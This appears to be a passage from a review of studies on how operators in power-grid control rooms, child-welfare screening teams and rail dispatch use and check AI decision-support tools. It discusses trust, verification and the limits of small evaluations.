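| Scenario | Run with ACAT | Time with / without ACAT | Penalty for changes with / without ACAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of voltage collapse after losing a line (medium) | First | 721 / 605 | 592 / 448 |
| Possible blackout (hard) | First | 746 / 560 | 876 / 565 |
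| Several overloaded lines (easy) | First | 630 / 417 | 491 / 568 |
| Voltage collapse after losing a transformer (medium) | First | 148 / 289 | 370 / 203 |
| Overloads after losing a transformer (medium) | Second | 918 / 468 | 182 / 369 |

He was slower with ACAT in four of the five scenarios. In three of those four, he had used ACAT first, so he had the benefit of practice when he worked without it. Practice cannot explain the difference in time in the other two scenarios. He was faster with ACAT in the voltage collapse after the loss of a transformer, although the scenario was new to him, and he took almost twice as long with ACAT in the last scenario, although he had solved it before.

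That last scenario is also the best evidence that ACAT could help. With its advice, he changed the grid about half as much as in his earlier run without it. When he later solved the scenario a third time, without ACAT, the penalty rose to 285, so practice alone probably does not explain the improvement. Still, this is one person in one scenario, and in three of the other four the penalty was higher with ACAT.

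In five of the seven scenarios, his average trust in ACAT was between 1.73 and 2.29 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures. After the first scenario, he rated ACAT about as highly as the procedures for reliability, competence and understandability, but his ratings of ACAT soon fell. He said he had not used ACAT long enough to know how reliable it was.

**Workload.** He rated his workload about the same with and without ACAT. The heart measurements suggested more strain with ACAT in three scenarios, and some of them did in a fourth. In the last scenario in the table, he rated the run with ACAT as more demanding, but his heartbeat suggested more strain without it. There were too few runs for either the ratings or the heart measurements to be reliable.

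### How the participant verified ACAT's advice

He could compare a recommendation with the manual and his own experience, or try it in the second simulator to see whether any limits would still be broken. The researchers noted that in two scenarios he made more of these checks when he had ACAT, to confirm its advice. A recommendation can therefore add work if the operator has to understand it, test it and think of an alternative. He reported that interpreting ACAT's results took longer than solving the problem without them, and he avoided the tool in many scenarios.

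Part of the difficulty was that ACAT referred to parts of the network by number. Operators know substations by name, so the operator had to translate each recommendation before he could judge it. Wenskovitch and colleagues note that operators would not have time to do this in an emergency.

He also found that ACAT recommended load shedding, which means cutting off customers, too often. Operators treat it as a last resort, and for low voltage the manual allowed it only if the voltage fell below 90% of normal and might collapse. He resolved every scenario without it. ACAT also never suggested some common remedies, such as switching lines or starting power plants that were offline. He could notice these faults because he saw an action he considered excessive on the screen and knew what was missing from the list, whereas he would have had no such clue about a closed substation.

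Two of the runs show the limits of verification: the testing tool can fail, and the operator may not carry out the solution that passed. In the hard scenario, the simulator's analysis of possible equipment losses stopped working when a blackout was close, so he lost the normal means of testing a proposal. In the voltage collapse after the loss of a transformer, he had ACAT's advice and found a solution in the second simulator that removed every violation. He then left out one of the steps on the "real" grid, confident that he didn't need it, and violations remained.

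Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that ACAT gave technical help that the participant did not trust, but the data support this in some scenarios at most. The participant was right to distrust ACAT when it recommended needless load shedding, so a low trust rating alone does not show under-reliance. The study is more useful for identifying what to fix in the prototype, which was its main purpose.

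### Sibyl: which information child-welfare screeners found helpful

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with child abuse screeners in the United States, whose task is similar to that of control-room operators. Screeners read reports of possible abuse and decide which ones to investigate. In the Colorado county that took part, teams spend five to ten minutes on each case. A model estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years and converts the estimate into a risk score from 1 to 20.

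When three teams tried the score on past cases, they tended to ignore it if it disagreed with their own view. One team also said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it properly. The score fails the problem check because a screener has to decide whether to investigate now, while the model predicts a removal that may happen much later.

The researchers designed several views to accompany the score, but dropped one that showed similar past cases because screeners feared it would bias them. They tested the rest with 13 screeners and 12 data and social scientists who had no screening experience. Participants read real case descriptions with the names changed, alongside invented data, and decided whether to investigate. After each case, they marked any views that had helped. The screeners completed 73 case analyses and the other group 75.

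| View | What it shows | Helpful to screeners | Helpful to non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-specific details | How much each factor raised or lowered the score in this case | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Factor distributions | The factors in past cases with the same score, and how many of those children the authorities removed | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Sandbox | How the score would change if a factor were different | 16.4% | 22.6% |
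| Factor importance | Which factors matter most to the model in general | 0% | 0% |

Case-specific details rank the factors behind the model for the child in the current case, while factor importance ranks them for the model as a whole. Screeners said that general information could be useful in training but was too much for an active case. This supports Endsley's distinction between information for the current decision and explanations that build an understanding of the system. The default page showed the case-specific details, so some people may have chosen it because they saw it first and had little time to look further.

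The wording also needed work. Developers would call screeners' "risk factors" positive contributions and their "protective factors" negative contributions, which sounds like the opposite of what screeners mean. The model used more than 400 factors, many with almost no effect, so the researchers cut the default list to ten. They also replaced entries marked "false" with plain statements, such as that a child has no siblings.

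### Why a helpful display can lead to a wrong decision

People rate how helpful a display is before they find out whether the decision was right. In this study nobody could find out, because the data behind the scores were invented and had no real outcomes. Zytek and colleagues state that they did not measure decision quality.

Suppose a model gives a child a low score because the records show no earlier reports, but neighbours have reported the family several times under another name. The case-specific details would correctly list the lack of reports as a reason for the low score. One screener might find this clear, mark the details as helpful and wrongly close the case. Another screener, who remembers the family, might also mark them as helpful because they exposed the error.

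The screeners' reasons for their trust raise the same problem. The most common, given in 10 of the 43 answers that accompanied moderate or high trust, was that the score agreed with their intuition. A display that confirms what people already believe will feel helpful, but it can't correct them if they are mistaken. The non-experts rated the case-specific details about as highly as the screeners did, although one of them admitted having "no idea what is going on" in a case and just following the model. Their rating is therefore unlikely to reflect an ability to tell good scores from bad ones.

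A few comments show people checking the model's output. In three of the 13 answers that accompanied low trust, the screener pointed to an important fact that the model had not taken into account, such as that the case was a matter for the police. Another participant noticed that the model counted the parents' missing dates of birth as protective, and doubted that this made sense. These examples show that the view can reveal missing factors and odd reasoning, but not how often screeners missed such problems.

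Accuracy would be hard to measure even with real cases. If screeners decide against an investigation, nobody looks into the family unless a new report arrives, so a wrong decision may never be discovered.

### A visual tool for train dispatchers

*Visual Analytics for Supporting Conflict Resolution in Large Railway Networks* presents a tool that Schlegel, Jentner and colleagues designed with experts from RFI, which runs the Italian rail network. A conflict arises when a delay leaves two trains needing the same section of track at the same time. The signalling system prevents a collision, but the dispatcher has to decide which train goes first. According to the paper, existing software already recommends a decision, but most dispatchers ignore it because it gives no reasons. They rely on experience instead, which works well because the same conflicts often recur every day, but helps less when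 a dispatcher is new or working in another region.

The proposed screen has five parts:

- **The model.** A decision tree based on dispatchers' experience selects a prediction model for the situation, for instance according to the weekday and time. The screen highlights the path through the tree and names the three factors that matter most to the selected model.
- **The measures.** Bars compare the predicted costs and times for the two choices.
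- **The balance.** Lines connect each measure with the train it favours.
- **The timetables.** Two timetables, side by side, show the effects of letting either train go first.
- **The history.** A list shows what the models recommended in similar conflicts and what dispatchers decided.

The side-by-side timetables are the most useful part for the constraint check, because they show a dispatcher what happens to a particular train when that train matters more than the total delay. The decision tree helps with the problem check. If the tool has chosen a model for ordinary traffic during a storm, the dispatcher can see this and select another branch.

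However, the freedom to change models could also weaken the check. In one of the paper's two use cases, the dispatcher disagrees with the factors the tool has used, chooses another branch and gets the opposite recommendation. This is good practice if the new model fits the situation better, but a dispatcher who tries models until one agrees with them learns nothing from the agreement. Schlegel and colleagues mention confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, as a risk in dispatchers' decisions. The history is also a weak check, because it shows how often dispatchers followed the models but not what would have happened if the other train had gone first.

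The experts contributed to the design. For example, they explained that dispatchers usually look only about 30 minutes ahead because the consequences become too complicated after that, so the designers kept the screen simple. The experts also thought that dispatchers' trust in the existing models could be improved. But the designers walked through the use cases themselves, and the paper reports no test in which dispatchers used the tool.

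### How much evidence there is

Designs in this field are often not tested with users. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, searched four databases in May 2025 for work on how control-room operators interact with AI-based decision support. They included 81 studies, 43 of them from 2015 or later. They analysed the 25 of these that dealt in some depth with situation awareness, trust or explainability.

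Only 11 of the 25 studies included a user-centred assessment, and only three of those 11 had also involved users in the design. Seven described a design without assessing it. Four studies came from electric power and four from nuclear power, but only two from railways and one from air traffic control. Twenty dealt with situation awareness, 12 with trust and seven with explainability, but only three dealt with all of these. Mancuso and colleagues add that researchers seldom measure trust rigorously.

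A study did not have to show better decisions to be counted among the 11. The reviewed studies often used questionnaires and interviews, and the review does not report how many included wrong advice or a comparison group. On the other hand, the search required terms for both control rooms and decision support, so it would have missed experiments described in other words. The analysis also left out any study that measured decisions but did not discuss one of the three themes.

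AI4REALNET, a European research project running from October 2023 to March 2027, could add evidence from power grids, railways and air traffic, for which it develops AI support. The GridOptions evaluation acknowledges funding from the project. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report up to September 2025, the project has defined 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for its tests. It has also written procedures for measuring operators' workload, trust and experience on a shared platform. Separate programs test the AI under simulated failures and cyberattacks. Bessa's *AINETUS*, a presentation of the project's software, gives April 2026 as the planned date for combining the software's components at the French grid company RTE.

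Neither document contains results from operators, and as of early October the project does not appear to have published any from 2026. It is also unclear whether the tests will show how operators respond to faults. If the simulated failures only test the AI, they will show when its advice gets worse, but not whether a dispatcher or controller would notice.

### What realism adds, and what small studies leave open

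Studies with working operators reveal problems that simplified experiments leave out. In the Mars-landing experiments, the researchers trained everyone on the same charts, so nobody had to translate network numbers into substation names. Participants also didn't have to fit the task in among other screens or follow an operations manual. Such details can determine whether an operator has time for either check, and a small study with one or two experienced operators is often enough to find them.

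Practitioners also seem to rely on advice differently from novices. Many novices in the laboratory accepted wrong advice, while the ACAT participant avoided the tool and the child-welfare teams ignored scores they disagreed with. Zytek and colleagues' study compares the two groups directly, because both used the same tool. The non-experts said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, and the screeners in 15.6%. Results from novices may therefore exaggerate how much experts would over-rely on a new tool. But all these experts were new to the tools. Their caution might fade after a year of mostly good advice, and none of the studies followed practitioners long enough to find out.

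A small sample is a bigger limitation when researchers want to show that something does not happen. All eight GridOptions users completed their tasks, which is a complete result for TenneT at that time. It is weaker evidence for other companies, because a problem that affects one operator in ten would not appear in about 43% of random groups of eight (0.9⁸). With only one participant, as in the ACAT study, researchers can't separate the effect of the tool from that person's habits.

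More participants would not make up for a missing comparison. Suppose a grid company records 40 hours of overloads in the month before it introduces a tool and 30 in the month after. The tool may have helped, but the weather may also have been milder, or a power plant may have returned from maintenance. The ACAT study compared runs with and without the tool, although practice made the tool's effect harder to isolate. Researchers can recruit people from the field and still compare conditions, as they did with employees in the workforce-scheduling experiment and with professional controllers who received advice in different styles.

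Outside a scripted experiment, it is still hard to know which decisions were right. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic standard. Expert instructors assess AI agents on simulator exercises from a certified course for trainee controllers. This tests the agent on its own, but instructors could apply the same standard to a controller deciding whether to accept its advice.
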